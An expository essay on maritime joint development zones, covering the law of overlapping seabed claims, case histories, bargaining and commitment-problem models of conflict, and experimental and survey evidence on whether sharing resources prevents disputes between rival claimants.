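# Maritime joint development zones and conflict between rival claimants

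## What a joint development zone is

A joint development zone is a defined area of seabed that two states both claim, where they share the petroleum without settling who owns the seabed. A joint development agreement is the treaty or understanding that creates and governs the zone. Governments have signed such agreements in the Persian Gulf, the East China Sea, the Gulf of Thailand, the Timor Sea and elsewhere, often after boundary talks failed.

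In a joint development zone, two states that claim the same seabed agree to share its gas, though neither gives up its claim. The usual argument for sharing is commercial, since nobody earns anything from gas left under disputed water. But joint development also has a reputation for keeping the peace. Davenport (2011), in *Joint Development in Asia*, argued that it would do much to ease tension in the South China Sea, where several governments claim the same islands and waters. That was a hope about a future agreement, but past agreements can help show whether sharing gas makes a fight between rival claimants less likely. The answer depends largely on what the states were disputing and exactly what they signed.

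### How two states come to claim the same seabed

Most of today's overlapping claims follow from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty that sets out what coastal states may claim. A state has full sovereignty over the water within 12 nautical miles of its coast (a nautical mile is about 1.85 kilometres). Farther out it has only "sovereign rights", which here means the exclusive right to explore for and exploit resources. The exclusive economic zone extends to 200 nautical miles and covers the fish and the seabed. The continental shelf covers the seabed and what lies under it, also to 200 miles, or as far as 350 where the submerged edge of the continent extends that far. A state holds its shelf rights even if it has never drilled there, occupied the area or announced a claim.

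Ong (1999), in *Joint Development of Common Offshore Oil and Gas Deposits*, observed that when two states' coasts are less than 400 miles apart, their 200-mile zones overlap and both claims are legally valid. Beckman and Bernard, in *Framework for the Joint Development of Hydrocarbon Resources*, cite a UN figure that the 200-mile zone put 87 percent of the world's known offshore oil and gas fields under the jurisdiction of coastal states. Governments responded by drawing their claims as widely as they could.

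Distance is only one cause of maritime disputes. Firatli (2023), in *Governing disputed maritime areas*, distinguishes disagreements about how to divide an overlap from disagreements about whether a small piece of land is an island, with a 200-mile zone, or a rock, with only 12 miles. Other disputes are about who owns the land. These are particularly hard to settle because a government that has taught its public to see an islet as national territory cannot easily admit to bargaining over it.

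Even when nobody disputes who owns the land, two states may use different rules to draw the boundary at sea. Under the equidistance rule, the boundary is a median line, every point of which is equally far from both coasts. Under natural prolongation, the continental shelf is the underwater continuation of a state's land and belongs to that state as far as it extends, even past the median line. In the East China Sea around 1970, Japan relied on the median line and South Korea on natural prolongation, and each licensed oil companies in waters the other claimed. The International Court of Justice has since reduced the scope for disagreement. In a 2009 case between Romania and Ukraine, it set out three steps: draw a provisional equidistance line, adjust it if circumstances require, and check that the result is not grossly out of proportion to the lengths of the two coasts. States can still disagree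 about where the provisional line runs and which circumstances justify adjusting it.

*The Joint Development of Offshore Oil and Gas* (Miyoshi 1999) reports a 1996 count of 379 potential maritime boundaries, of which states had agreed 136 wholly or in part. The other 243, or 64 percent, were undrawn. Miyoshi adds that far fewer of these were actively disputed, since neighbours tend to leave a boundary undrawn until one of them wants to drill.

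Many governments will not let a court draw the boundary for them. According to Firatli, by July 2021, 43 of the convention's 168 parties had used their right to exclude boundary disputes, completely or in part, from its compulsory procedures. Beckman and Bernard note that where a court is available, the side that expects to win has little reason to share.

### The duty to try

Articles 74(3) and 83(3) of the convention set out, in identical wording, what states must do until they agree on a boundary. The first applies to the exclusive economic zone and the second to the continental shelf. States must "make every effort to enter into provisional arrangements of a practical nature" and must not "jeopardize or hamper the reaching of the final agreement". A provisional arrangement can be almost anything useful, from a fisheries deal to a joint moratorium on drilling. Joint development is the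 best-known kind for oil and gas.

A dispute between Guyana and Suriname shows what the duty requires. In 2000, Davenport recounts, two Surinamese vessels ordered an oil rig and drill ship working for the company CGX under a Guyanese concession to leave disputed waters. In 2007, an arbitral tribunal found both governments at fault. It held that Suriname should have opened a dialogue when it learned of the plans, and that its threat also violated the general prohibition on force. Guyana should have given detailed notice, invited Suriname to observe, and offered to share the results and any financial benefit.

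The tribunal also found that a state may carry out seismic surveys, which map the rock with sound waves, in disputed waters because they leave no permanent physical mark. Exploratory drilling does leave one, so by allowing it Guyana had breached the duty not to jeopardize a settlement.

States must negotiate in good faith and be ready to make concessions, but they need not reach agreement. Beckman and Bernard find no obligation to create a joint development zone in either the convention or customary law, which consists of what states do consistently because they believe the law requires it. Miyoshi agrees, and holds that a state may not start pumping alone if the other refuses its offer of joint development. If he is right, either state can block gas production by refusing.

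The penalty for ignoring that veto may be slight. In a 2017 dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state acting in a disputed area under a good-faith claim does not violate its neighbour's sovereign rights, even if a later judgment awards the area to the neighbour. Firatli concludes that a government that drills first is unlikely to be held liable afterwards. The separate duty not to jeopardize a settlement still applies, but it seems unlikely to stop a determined state by itself.

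### Joint development, unitization and shared revenue

Oil and gas, unlike coal, can flow underground. Rock, gas and water press on a reservoir in a rough balance, and a well at one end changes conditions throughout. Under the "rule of capture" in early American oil law, a landowner owned whatever came up his well, including oil that had flowed from beneath his neighbour's field, so everyone with a well had reason to pump fast. This competitive pumping from a shared reservoir, called a drainage race, lowers the pressure and the total amount that can be recovered. American courts later replaced unrestricted capture with mutual rights and duties among the owners of a common pool. The law between countries is less settled, though Ong found no international case in which a court had treated capture as the governing rule.

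The engineers' remedy for a reservoir that crosses an agreed boundary is unitization, which means running the reservoir as a single field and dividing the output by a formula. Britain and Norway fixed their North Sea boundary in 1965 and promised to cooperate over any field that straddled it. In 1976 they agreed to run the Frigg gas field in this way.

Joint development uses the same engineering as cross-border unitization, but the states involved have no agreed boundary. Miyoshi defines it as a provisional arrangement between governments for the practical purpose of exploring for or exploiting petroleum beyond the territorial sea. His definition excludes contracts between a government and an oil company. Writers disagree about whether the term should include cross-border unitization. Ong includes it, as do Beckman and Bernard, who wanted as many working examples as possible. The Indonesian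 jurist Mochtar Kusuma-Atmadja objected that unitization was merely a familiar technique of the petroleum industry.

The wide definition is fine for a lawyer collecting model clauses but misleading for anyone studying conflict. Britain and Norway had no seabed dispute left when they unitized the Frigg gas field, so their peaceful cooperation is no evidence about states that still have one. Including such cases would make sharing resources seem to reduce conflict more than it does.

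The same caution applies to the agreement of 22 February 1958 between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, which often heads lists of joint development agreements. It concerns the Fasht Abu Sa'fah oil field in the Persian Gulf. (One widely cited paper places it in the Red Sea, perhaps by confusion with the zone that Saudi Arabia and Sudan created there in 1974.) In 1941 the Bahrain Petroleum Company obtained exploration rights in the field. Saudi Arabia objected, the company suspended work, and the two governments began talks. Bahrain proposed splitting the field, but the governments could not agree how. British officials were still discussing the matter in 1957. *Seabed frontier between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia* (1957), a Foreign Office file in the AGDA digital archive, includes an enquiry about whether to encourage Bahrain's ruler to ask King Saud in person for a share of the oil.

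Saudi Arabia and Bahrain eventually agreed on a boundary that did not determine how they shared the revenue. They drew it so that the whole field fell on the Saudi side, inside a defined six-sided area. Saudi Arabia may exploit that area however it chooses, and it pays Bahrain half of the net revenue. The payment does not affect Saudi sovereignty or administration there. Each state also took one of two disputed islets.

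Ong classifies this agreement as joint development, and Miyoshi classifies it as joint development with a settled boundary. Under the narrower definition, it is a delimitation (a boundary fixed by treaty or judgment) with revenue sharing, rather than joint development or unitization. Bahrain gave up its claim to the field and received a share of the revenue. In a joint development zone, no state gives up its claim, so a later government can revive the dispute.

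### Three ways of running a zone

In the simplest arrangement, one state manages the field, deducts its costs and pays the other a share. Several early agreements worked this way, and the Bahrain–Saudi payments follow the same pattern. This model fell out of favour because the state that only collects the money fears it will seem to have accepted the other's control, whatever the treaty's wording. Beckman and Bernard point to one revival, a 2009 exchange of letters between Brunei and Malaysia.

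In a more common arrangement, each state licenses its own companies, which must then form a joint venture. One company is usually the operator, and they divide the costs and the output. Japan and South Korea adopted a version of this in 1974. They settled whose law applies by using, in each block, the law of the state whose licensee is the operator. A commission of officials from both states meets only to consult.

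The most ambitious option is a joint authority, a body that both states set up to license, supervise and tax operations in the zone. It has its own legal personality and can sign contracts. Saudi Arabia and Sudan created an early one, and Malaysia and Thailand created another. Since neither state's petroleum law applies by default, the two must write new rules that investors will trust, and that takes time. Malaysia and Thailand agreed on the principle in 1979 but did not agree on the authority's constitution until 1990.

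The choice depends mostly on whether either government will accept the other's law in the zone. A state may accept it if its own claim is weak, if the area is small, or if its neighbour knows far more about regulating oil. A joint authority tends to suit better where the overlap is large and both claims are sound. The states with the most to fight about are therefore likely to need a joint authority, which requires more cooperation than any other form.

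Gas is harder to share than oil. Governments can divide oil, or the revenue from it, at the wellhead and have little left to settle. Gas needs a pipeline and often a liquefaction plant, and the state where the gas comes ashore gets the jobs, fees and taxes. Beckman and Bernard observe that many agreements don't cover these benefits, so two states can agree on how to split the gas and still deadlock over where to land it.

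### Keeping the claim, and getting a company to come

The without-prejudice clause makes it possible for governments to sign, because it provides that nothing done under the agreement strengthens or weakens either side's claim. A concession made for the sake of the zone therefore cannot count against a state in later boundary talks or in court, and ministers can tell their public that they have surrendered nothing.

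The protection is only legal, so control of disputed territory can change even while both claims survive. In November 1971 Iran and Sharjah, now one of the United Arab Emirates, reached an understanding over the island of Abu Musa. Neither gave up its claim or recognized the other's, and they were to split the oil revenue equally. Iranian troops landed on the island the day the understanding became public, and under its terms Iran had full jurisdiction over the areas they occupied.

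Oil companies also put pressure on claimants to sign. Anderson, a law of the sea specialist whom Beckman and Bernard cite, puts the normal span from first survey to dismantled platform at 40 or 50 years, and most of the spending comes before any income. A licence from one claimant may be worthless if a court gives the area to the other, and a patrol boat may stop the work long before any ruling, as happened to CGX. So companies mostly want a boundary or an agreement between the claimants before they commit serious money.

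If few companies will drill in contested waters, the realistic alternative to sharing is often an idle field, which gives rivals less to fight about than a producing one. So if a zone stays peaceful after an agreement, the agreement may not be the reason, because the area may already have been calm.

Beckman and Bernard warn that the more claimants know about the resources under the seabed, the more expansive their claims become and the less they will compromise. A zone may therefore be easiest to create before anyone knows whether it holds any resources.

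### Four things "success" can mean

When governments or scholars call a joint development zone successful, they may mean any of four outcomes, and a zone can achieve one while failing at the other three.

The outcome most relevant to conflict is that neither state threatens, displays or uses force over the resource. It is also the easiest outcome to wrongly credit to a joint development zone, because most undrawn maritime boundaries never lead to a confrontation anyway.

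The next stage is production, when oil or gas comes ashore and both governments receive revenue. A zone can fail at this stage for reasons unrelated to the rivalry, such as dry wells or a poor market. In 1987 Japan and South Korea cut the number of wells their companies had to drill from eleven to seven because of the state of the crude oil market.

Some people mean better relations overall, in matters unrelated to the seabed. Miyoshi regards this as an incidental "by-product", with the revenue helping to soften otherwise bad relations while it lasts. If the improvement comes from revenue, a zone that produces nothing cannot improve relations this way. The causation may also run the other way. Beckman and Bernard list a certain level of mutual trust among the conditions for reaching an agreement, so the states that agree to share may be those that already got along.

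The last outcome is a final boundary, which a provisional arrangement is supposed to lead to. A working zone may well delay it, because agreements commonly run for decades and neither government has much reason to reopen the boundary dispute once gas is flowing. Malaysia and Thailand promised in 1979 to keep negotiating their boundary, but Japan and South Korea signed a fifty-year agreement without such a promise.

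## Theory: when sharing should prevent a fight, and when it should not

Two governments that fight over a gas field lose resources they could have divided between them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) takes the central puzzle about war to be why governments that know fighting will be expensive fail to agree beforehand on terms they would both prefer. Sharing gas can prevent a fight only if it removes whatever stops them from reaching such a deal.

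### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B both claim a field worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 50 minus 10, or 40, to each side. Both sides do better with any division that gives each more than 40, so A's share can fall anywhere between 40 and 60. Political scientists call this the bargaining range. In general, if A would win with probability p, the range runs from p minus A's costs to p plus B's costs, with the costs written as fractions of the prize.

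The range depends on each side's chance of winning. If A would win four times out of five, it will not settle for less than 70, and B will let it have as much as 90. A would therefore rather fight than accept an equal split. With these costs, an equal split prevents a fight only if neither side's chance of winning is above 60 percent. The range also narrows as a share of the prize if the prize grows and the costs of war do not. If a discovery doubles the field's value to 200 and war still costs each side 10, the range at even odds becomes 90 to 110. That is 45 to 55 percent of the prize, half as wide as before.

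Fearon assumes that governments do not prefer an even chance of the whole prize to a guaranteed half, and that they can divide the prize as finely as they like. They may still disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 65 percent, each may hold out for 55 percent of the prize after allowing for its losses from fighting, and no split satisfies both. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Fearon notes that before their war of 1904, Japan could not simply tell Russia how good its forces were, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A joint zone does little about this cause of war, because two claimants that survey the seabed together learn what is under it but not how hard the other would fight.

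### Dividing the money and leaving the title open

If any split between 40 and 60 would do, the claimants could draw a line through the field and drill on either side of it. A joint development zone is a more complicated way to reach the same split, so claimants who choose one must want to leave open a question that a line would settle. Ma Ying-jeou, a former president of Taiwan, gave the usual explanation: "although sovereignty cannot be divided, resources can still be shared" (quoted in Meierding 2017, *Joint development in the South China Sea*).

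Suppose two governments each value a field's revenue at 30 and the title to the seabed at 70, and each expects 40 from fighting. Only one can hold the title, and the other would receive at most the 30 of revenue, so no final settlement satisfies both. In a joint development zone, they split the revenue, 15 each, and leave the title open. If each side thinks it has an even chance of getting the title some day, its claim is worth 35. The whole arrangement is then worth 50 to each side, more than it expects from fighting.

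If the values are reversed, so that the revenue is worth 70 and the title 30, the two sides don't need a zone, because one can take the title and the other most of the money. The 1958 agreement between Saudi Arabia and Bahrain was roughly of this kind.

In the case where the title is worth more, the zone lasts only while A's unresolved claim to the title keeps its value. A gets 15 in revenue, so it must value that claim at 25 or more to keep sharing. The title accounts for 70 of the original 100 and remains in dispute throughout, so A must believe it has at least a 36 percent chance of eventually winning it. If the other side's patrols or a new base on a nearby islet push that belief lower, A would rather fight while its chances in a war are still even.

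Fearon doubts that anything states fight over is indivisible by nature. States can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land, and as late as 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Dividing territory has since become harder, mainly because it hurts leaders politically at home.

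In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that two states could assign even a truly indivisible object by lottery, with the same odds as a war and none of the damage. In the first example, the lottery would be worth 50 to each state, compared with 40 for war. But the loser may refuse to hand the object over. A court is the closest equivalent to such a lottery for maritime claimants, and many governments have refused in advance to let one decide their boundaries. When a joint zone leaves the claims open, neither state has to accept a loss yet.

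Powell also shows how a government's risk of losing office can shrink the range of deals both sides would accept. Suppose A's ruling group keeps 80 percent of whatever the country gets and must leave 20 percent to its domestic rivals. If it fights and wins, it has a 90 percent chance of staying in power. If it fights and loses, everyone in the country gets nothing. If it signs a deal, its chance of staying in power is only 50 percent. With the same war costs as before, the group will accept nothing below about 59, although the country as a whole would gain from anything above 40. B still won't concede more than 60, so both sides would accept only a deal that gives A between about 59 and 60.

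A without-prejudice clause can widen the range again by reducing the political risk that the signatories face at home. If it raises the ministers' chance of politically surviving the signature to 80 percent, the least they will accept falls to about 44, even though the gas and the military odds do not change.

### The drainage race as a game

So far the field has been a fixed prize, but in a drainage race the prize shrinks as the claimants hurry to empty it.

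Suppose two states agree on a rate of pumping. If both keep to the deal, each earns 50. If one pumps as fast as it can while the other keeps to the deal, the first earns 60 and the second 15. If both pump as fast as they can, each earns 30. The total is therefore 100 when both keep to the deal, 75 when only one does, and 60 when neither does. In a single round, each state earns more by pumping as fast as it can whatever the other does, since 60 beats 50 and 30 beats 15, so both do and each earns 30. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

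The deal can hold if the game is repeated. Suppose each state keeps to the agreed rate as long as the other does, and pumps at full capacity forever after any breach. A state that cheats gains 10 once, by earning 60 instead of 50, and loses 20 in every later round, by earning 30 instead of 50. If a state values each round at a fraction d of the one before it, those later losses are worth 20d/(1 − d) today. Cooperation lasts if they are worth at least 10, which requires d to be at least one third.

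That threshold is low. A government that discounts the future by 10 percent a year values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain today. It would keep the deal even if its partner took ten years to notice a breach, because 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35, which is still above the threshold.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when a field is depleting, because there is less gas to lose in later rounds. If output also falls by 10 percent a year, next year is worth only 0.81 of this one, and cooperation survives a delay in detection of five years instead of ten. If both states can foresee the last round, the deal should fail altogether. Both will pump in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Cheating in the round before therefore loses them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real governments do not know which year will be the last, so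 this argument is too strong. But cheating should still be more tempting late in a field's life, and cooperation should be more stable in a zone with several fields of different ages than in a zone with one.

Qatar and Iran both extract gas from the world's largest natural gas reservoir, which lies under the Persian Gulf. Qatar calls its part the North Field and Iran calls its part South Pars, and the Gulf Research Center reports that they do not jointly develop the structure as a whole. Dehnavi and Yegorov, two economists who modelled the field, concluded that a joint extraction path could exist on which neither country could do better without the other doing worse. They thought the countries were unlikely to follow such a path, because each country's private incentives differ from the common goal.

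The drainage game does not include force. The race to drill wastes gas, but it leads to a fight only if the state left with 15 responds by sending ships instead of drilling its own wells. That seems most likely when that state has no rig or company ready to drill. Meierding lists military action as one possible response to unilateral drilling, along with diplomatic censure and economic sanctions. An agreement that stops either side from drilling alone therefore removes a likely trigger for force, even if the two states never pump the gas efficiently together.

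Some of that restraint would exist without an agreement, because companies are wary of contested fields. If companies demand terms that cost the lone driller more than 10, the driller earns less than 50 and has no reason to cheat.

A long future can also make a deal harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must first choose one deal among many and then enforce it. The more the future matters, the easier enforcement becomes, but the more each side gains by holding out for better terms. Take a field that yields 100 a year for 40 years. Five extra percentage points are worth 200 over its life, while a year's delay costs a state at most the 50 it would have earned that year, so it could hold out for nearly four years and still gain. The gas also stays in the ground during the delay, which makes the loss smaller. On a field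 with five years left, the same five points are worth 25, and even one year's delay costs more than that. The biggest fields should therefore have the slowest negotiations. Malaysia and Thailand took eleven years to get from a principle to a constitution for their joint authority, which fits this pattern, but a single case is also consistent with many other explanations.

### When one side is about to become stronger

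Threats of retaliation protect the drainage deal because a cheated state survives to carry them out. Fearon's counterexample is two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition cannot help them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. They face a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later be able and tempted to break it. The more common version between states arises when power is shifting.

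Suppose the prize now yields 100 in every period, the winner of a war keeps it for good, and war still costs each side 10. A's chance of winning is 0.5 in the present period, but B's chance rises to 0.9 in the next period and stays there. T periods follow the present one, and both sides value future income as much as present income.

If A fights now, it expects half of 100(1 + T), less 10, which is 40 + 50T.

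If A waits, B can offer it the whole 100 this period. But B cannot credibly promise as much later, because from next period on it could fight and expect 90T − 10. B would therefore leave A at most the remainder, 10T + 10, over those later periods. This makes the best peaceful offer worth 110 + 10T to A.

A attacks when 40 + 50T is greater than 110 + 10T, where T is the number of later periods. With one later period, A gets 90 from fighting and 120 from peace, so it waits. With two, it gets 140 from fighting and 130 from peace, so it attacks. This is a preventive attack, meaning force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In Fearon's own version, B keeps everything that the two save by avoiding a later war, so A's payoff from peace drops to 90 + 10T. A still attacks when there are two later periods.

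An even split in all three periods would give each state 150, more than the 140 that either expects from war. B would be willing to promise this today, but A knows that B would have an incentive to demand more in the next period. Fearon stresses that A fears the peace terms it will have to accept once B is strong, even if it does not expect B to attack.

Powell reduces this and several other commitment problems to one condition: fighting breaks out when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides save by staying at peace. In the example with two later periods, the value of fighting to B rises from 140 now to 170 in the next period. This shift of 30 exceeds the 20 that peace saves. Tingley points out that when one side expects to grow stronger, a greater chance of continued interaction makes war more likely, the reverse of its effect in the drainage game.

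### Could gas revenue shift power this much?

A jump in B's odds from 0.5 to 0.9 in one period is very large, and a war cost of 10 is very small for a field that yields 100 in each period. If war instead cost each side 1,000, or ten periods of output, A would need at least 52 later periods before it gained by attacking, even with the same jump. If a period is one year, that is longer than the normal life of an offshore project. Gas revenue also arrives slowly, and in a shared zone both sides receive it.

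Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled disputes over something that makes its holder stronger. He found that no war occurs as long as the military odds change smoothly with what each side holds. The state making the demands asks for slightly more each time, but never so much that the other would rather fight. If small gains improve the odds enough, the concessions continue until the weaker state has little or nothing left. Under this model, one partner's share of a joint zone could keep shrinking without any fighting.

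In the model, war becomes possible when a small transfer makes the odds of winning jump, as when a state gains a foothold across a river or a mountain range. Powell adds that the jump must be fairly large if war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If war destroys a fifth, the odds must shift by at least 25 percentage points. A share of one gas field seems unlikely to shift them that much.

A disputed island might give whoever holds it a military advantage that it could use to demand more later. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and Fearon argues that the Finns refused largely because they did not trust him to stop there. Where a disputed islet could hold an airstrip or a missile battery, dividing the gas around it does not settle the more dangerous question of who controls the islet.

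Revenue could also matter if it went mainly to one side, or if that side had very little other income to spend on its forces. Petroleum can also give a state bargaining power without changing the military balance. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait as an effort to prevent Iraq from becoming an oil hegemon with great bargaining power over the United States. But that case involved the reserves of several countries, and few disputed fields are anywhere near that large.

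Meierding takes the danger more seriously, arguing that oil is a strategic resource and that reapportioning it could upset a finely tuned balance of power between rivals. Their governments may believe this, which would be enough to stop them from signing an agreement. But for most fields, she seems to overstate how much equal shares would affect that balance.

Power is much more likely to shift because of general economic growth or rearmament, which a zone does not affect. In principle, a rising state can make itself safer by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. Equal shares of gas are compensation of this kind, but they offset only the strength that comes from the gas. If B's odds of winning are rising because its navy has doubled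 in size, A has the same reason to attack with the zone as without it.

### Does cooperation spread?

In all of these models, governments' goals stay the same. Functionalists, a school of thought in international relations, expect cooperation to change those goals. They think states that manage a technical matter together, such as a gas field, will come to cooperate on political disputes as well. Meierding finds this hope among supporters of joint development in the South China Sea, who see a shared field as a way to build confidence. Oil and gas look like a sensible place to start because claimants can divide them, unlike political authority, and because a reservoir, unlike a shoal of fish, stays in place.

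Cooperation might spread because officials on a joint body learn whether the other side keeps its word as they exchange data and settle small problems. Sharing can also discourage war without trust, because a war that wrecks platforms and pipelines costs more once they are earning money. If that raises the cost of war from 10 to 20 for each side, the range in the first example widens from 40–60 to 30–70. However, a producing field is also a bigger prize, and if the prize and the costs both double, the range is still 40–60 percent of the prize.

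Either way, the zone has to operate before it can improve anything, and critics doubt that hostile states will get one operating. Meierding argues that rivals expect to be cheated and tend to treat the other side's gain as their own loss, and that their publics may see joint drilling as sharing with the enemy. She concludes from past agreements that political reconciliation has to precede or accompany joint production. If she is right, functionalists who credit shared gas for the friendship between two states have reversed cause and effect.

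The without-prejudice clause is another reason to doubt the functionalist argument. Functionalists expect technical cooperation to affect the boundary dispute, but the clause keeps the two separate. Officials may still come to trust each other, though the agreement is designed so that this trust does not oblige either state to change its position on the boundary.

### What each theory predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about the four outcomes that people call success.

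| Theory | No force over the gas | Production | Better relations | Final boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining range, with the title left open | Likely from the day of signature, while both sides still value their open claims | Possible, but haggling over terms may delay it | No change expected | Postponed, since settling the title would create a loser |
| Drainage race | Likely while neither side drills alone; less secure as the field runs down | Higher total output if the deal holds | No change expected | Little reason to settle while income flows |
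| Commitment problem | Unlikely to last if one side's power is about to jump | At risk, since the rising state will reopen the terms | Worse as power shifts | The rising state waits; the declining one wants to settle now |
| Functionalism | More secure the longer the states work together | Needed before the other benefits can follow | Improve after production begins | Easier as trust grows |
| Goodwill first | Depends on reconciliation, with or without a zone | Only with or after reconciliation | Improve before production begins | Follows relations, whatever happens in the zone |

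Zones that two states agree to share but never drill help to test these explanations. If the bargaining account is right, incidents over gas should become rarer as soon as the agreement exists, because neither state has a rig drilling alone for the other to chase away. Functionalism gives no reason to expect this decline, since the states have not worked together or earned anything from the zone. The goodwill account can easily explain it, because better relations could have led to both the agreement and the drop in incidents. States that signed while they were still enemies are therefore the most useful cases for distinguishing the goodwill account from the bargaining one.

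## Experiments and surveys: do people accept sharing?

In the bargaining models, a government accepts any deal worth more to it than fighting. Economists have tested that assumption in the laboratory by letting players pay a rival to stand aside. Political scientists have asked people in Japan and China which compromises they would let their governments make. The evidence is indirect, because the laboratory players sold their claims instead of sharing the prize, and the surveys were mostly about islands or whole disputes, not gas fields.

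### Paying a rival not to fight

For *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013), Kimbrough and Sheremeta recruited 104 undergraduates at a private American university. The students played 30 rounds, each with a new anonymous partner, for a prize of 60 laboratory francs, worth two dollars. In a fight, both players chose how much to spend, and neither got the money back. A player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending, so someone who spent 20 against a rival's 10 had a two-in-three chance of winning.

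If both players spend 15 francs, neither can gain by changing, because one more franc of spending adds slightly less than one franc of expected winnings. Each then expects a net gain of 15, which is half of 60 minus the 15 spent. In theory, a player should therefore accept any payment above 15 to stand aside, and the rival should be willing to pay up to 45.

Some pairs had to fight. In other pairs, one player could first make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A player who accepted a binding offer gave up the right to fight, but one who accepted a non-binding offer could still fight. Theory predicts that every binding offer will be about 15 and will succeed. It also predicts that nobody will make a non-binding offer, since the other player would keep the money and attack.

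| Result in francs, unless marked | No offer possible | Binding offer | Non-binding offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that fought | 100% | 32% | 86% |
| Average offer | None | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Spent by both players in a fight | 58.6 | 53.1 | 48.0 |
| Left for the pair, on average | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |

The drop from 100 to 32 percent shows that many people will avoid a fight when they can, but it is less impressive than it looks because players in the first group had no way to avoid one. The comparison between 32 and 86 percent is more informative, since both groups could make offers and only the enforcement differed.

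Even with enforcement, nearly a third of the deals failed. Students who refused a binding offer turned down 23 francs on average, though a fight in that group was worth only about 3.5. The usual explanations for bargaining failure do not fit well, because both players knew the size of the prize, neither was about to become stronger, and the deal could not be broken. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some players enjoyed winning for its own sake, or resented a poor offer from someone who had become the proposer by chance.

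Players accepted larger binding offers more often, taking 17 percent of those between 0 and 20 francs, 69 percent of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. The average accepted offer was 27.7 francs, or 46 percent of the prize. People may therefore reject a lopsided split even when it beats fighting, which would make the real bargaining range narrower than the theoretical one. But these players were equally strong, so their preference for near-equal shares is weak evidence about disputes in which one navy is much larger.

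Non-binding offers prevented slightly more fights than theory predicts. Proposers offered money in 370 of 540 encounters, and the other player accepted it 327 times. Only 78 of the 540 encounters ended without a fight, so in at least 249 encounters the other player took the money and fought anyway. Larger offers helped, but even offers above 40 francs prevented a fight less than half the time.

Pairs also spent less on a fight after a non-binding offer, about 48 francs per pair compared with 59 where no offer was possible. Kimbrough and Sheremeta attribute 61 percent of the total gain to this lower spending. The evidence for lower spending is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain. If offers had no effect on spending, a difference this large would still turn up about 7 percent of the time.

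Many joint development agreements probably fall between these two treatments, because governments sign them as legal commitments but often no court can compel a state to comply. Real agreements should still hold more often than non-binding offers did in the laboratory, for two reasons. A gas zone pays out over many years, so a state that breaks the deal loses later income, whereas the player who paid in the game handed over the whole sum at once. Neighbouring states also have to keep dealing with each other, whereas the players never knowingly met the same partner again.

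The game is also a buyout, in which one side takes the money and the other takes the whole prize, as in the 1958 deal between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. In a joint development zone, both sides keep their claims and have to go on working together, and the experiment did not test whether people can sustain that.

Finally, the stakes were tiny. A student who refused 23 francs gave up less than 80 cents, and only if that round was one of the five that counted for payment. Because students lost so little by choosing to fight, they may have rejected offers more often than cabinets would. But cabinets answer to publics who may also resent an unequal deal, and most citizens would personally lose just as little by refusing one.

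### Renting out a disputed islet

In *The Microfoundations of Territorial Disputes*, Tanaka (2016) surveyed 1,461 Japanese adults online about a compromise over Takeshima, a group of islets that South Korea controls and calls Dokdo. The survey took place in December 2012, when Japan's relations with its neighbours were very poor. Respondents read a fictional news report that the two governments had reached a deal, then said whether they supported it.

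In the basic version, Japan would rent Takeshima to South Korea for ten years for $20 million and spend the money on social welfare. Both countries would keep their rights to fish and to search for resources around the islets. Support was 41 percent, a large minority for such an unpopular subject at such a bad time.

Among respondents who instead read that Japan would sell the islets for the same 20 million dollars, support fell to 27.5 percent. When the sale price was 200 billion dollars, ten thousand times as much, support was still only 31 percent, and the increase was not statistically significant.

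The 14-point gap between renting and selling is the closest these studies come to testing the without-prejudice clause. Both versions offered the same payment and the same shared rights, but only the sale gave up Japan's claim for good. The low price for a permanent transfer could explain some of the gap, but raising the price enormously had little effect. Many respondents were probably objecting to the loss of title, as the bargaining account would predict.

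However, the rental was unusually favorable to Japan. Tanaka meant the wording to be neutral about ownership, but paying rent to another state implies that it is the owner. South Korea already holds the islets and would have little reason to accept. A joint development zone needs support in both countries, and a deal that pleases one public by implying that its country owns the area will probably offend the other.

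The experiment also cannot show how much the shared rights mattered, because every version of the rental included them. Some supporters may have liked the money for welfare or wanted the dispute to end. The scenarios presented the deal as already agreed, and people may be more willing to accept a finished agreement than to ask for one.

Another version of the rental report quoted an expert who expected the rental to provoke aggressive Chinese action over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Support fell to 27.5 percent, from 41 percent in the basic version. When the expert instead predicted no such action, support was 35 percent, not significantly different from the basic version. A government with several disputes may find it hard to win support for even a modest concession in one of them if voters think it will encourage another rival to act aggressively.

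Tanaka expected people who lived near a disputed territory to be more open to compromise, because they have more to gain from fishing and trade. He found this pattern in only one of four tests, the sale for 200 billion dollars. He also sent a postal survey to 396 adults on the Oki Islands, the nearest Japanese municipality to Takeshima. About a third of those who read the warning about China still supported the rental, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of islanders who read no warning. But only 26.5 percent of the islanders replied, and the main comparison used 73 people, too few to conclude that the warning had no effect or that coastal communities are especially likely to support joint development.

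### When people think territory cannot be divided

Fearon doubts that territory itself is indivisible. *Belief in territorial indivisibility and public preferences for dispute resolution* considers whether the people who care about a territory believe it is. If enough citizens believe that a place cannot be divided, their government may be unable to divide it, even if an economist could propose a way to do so.

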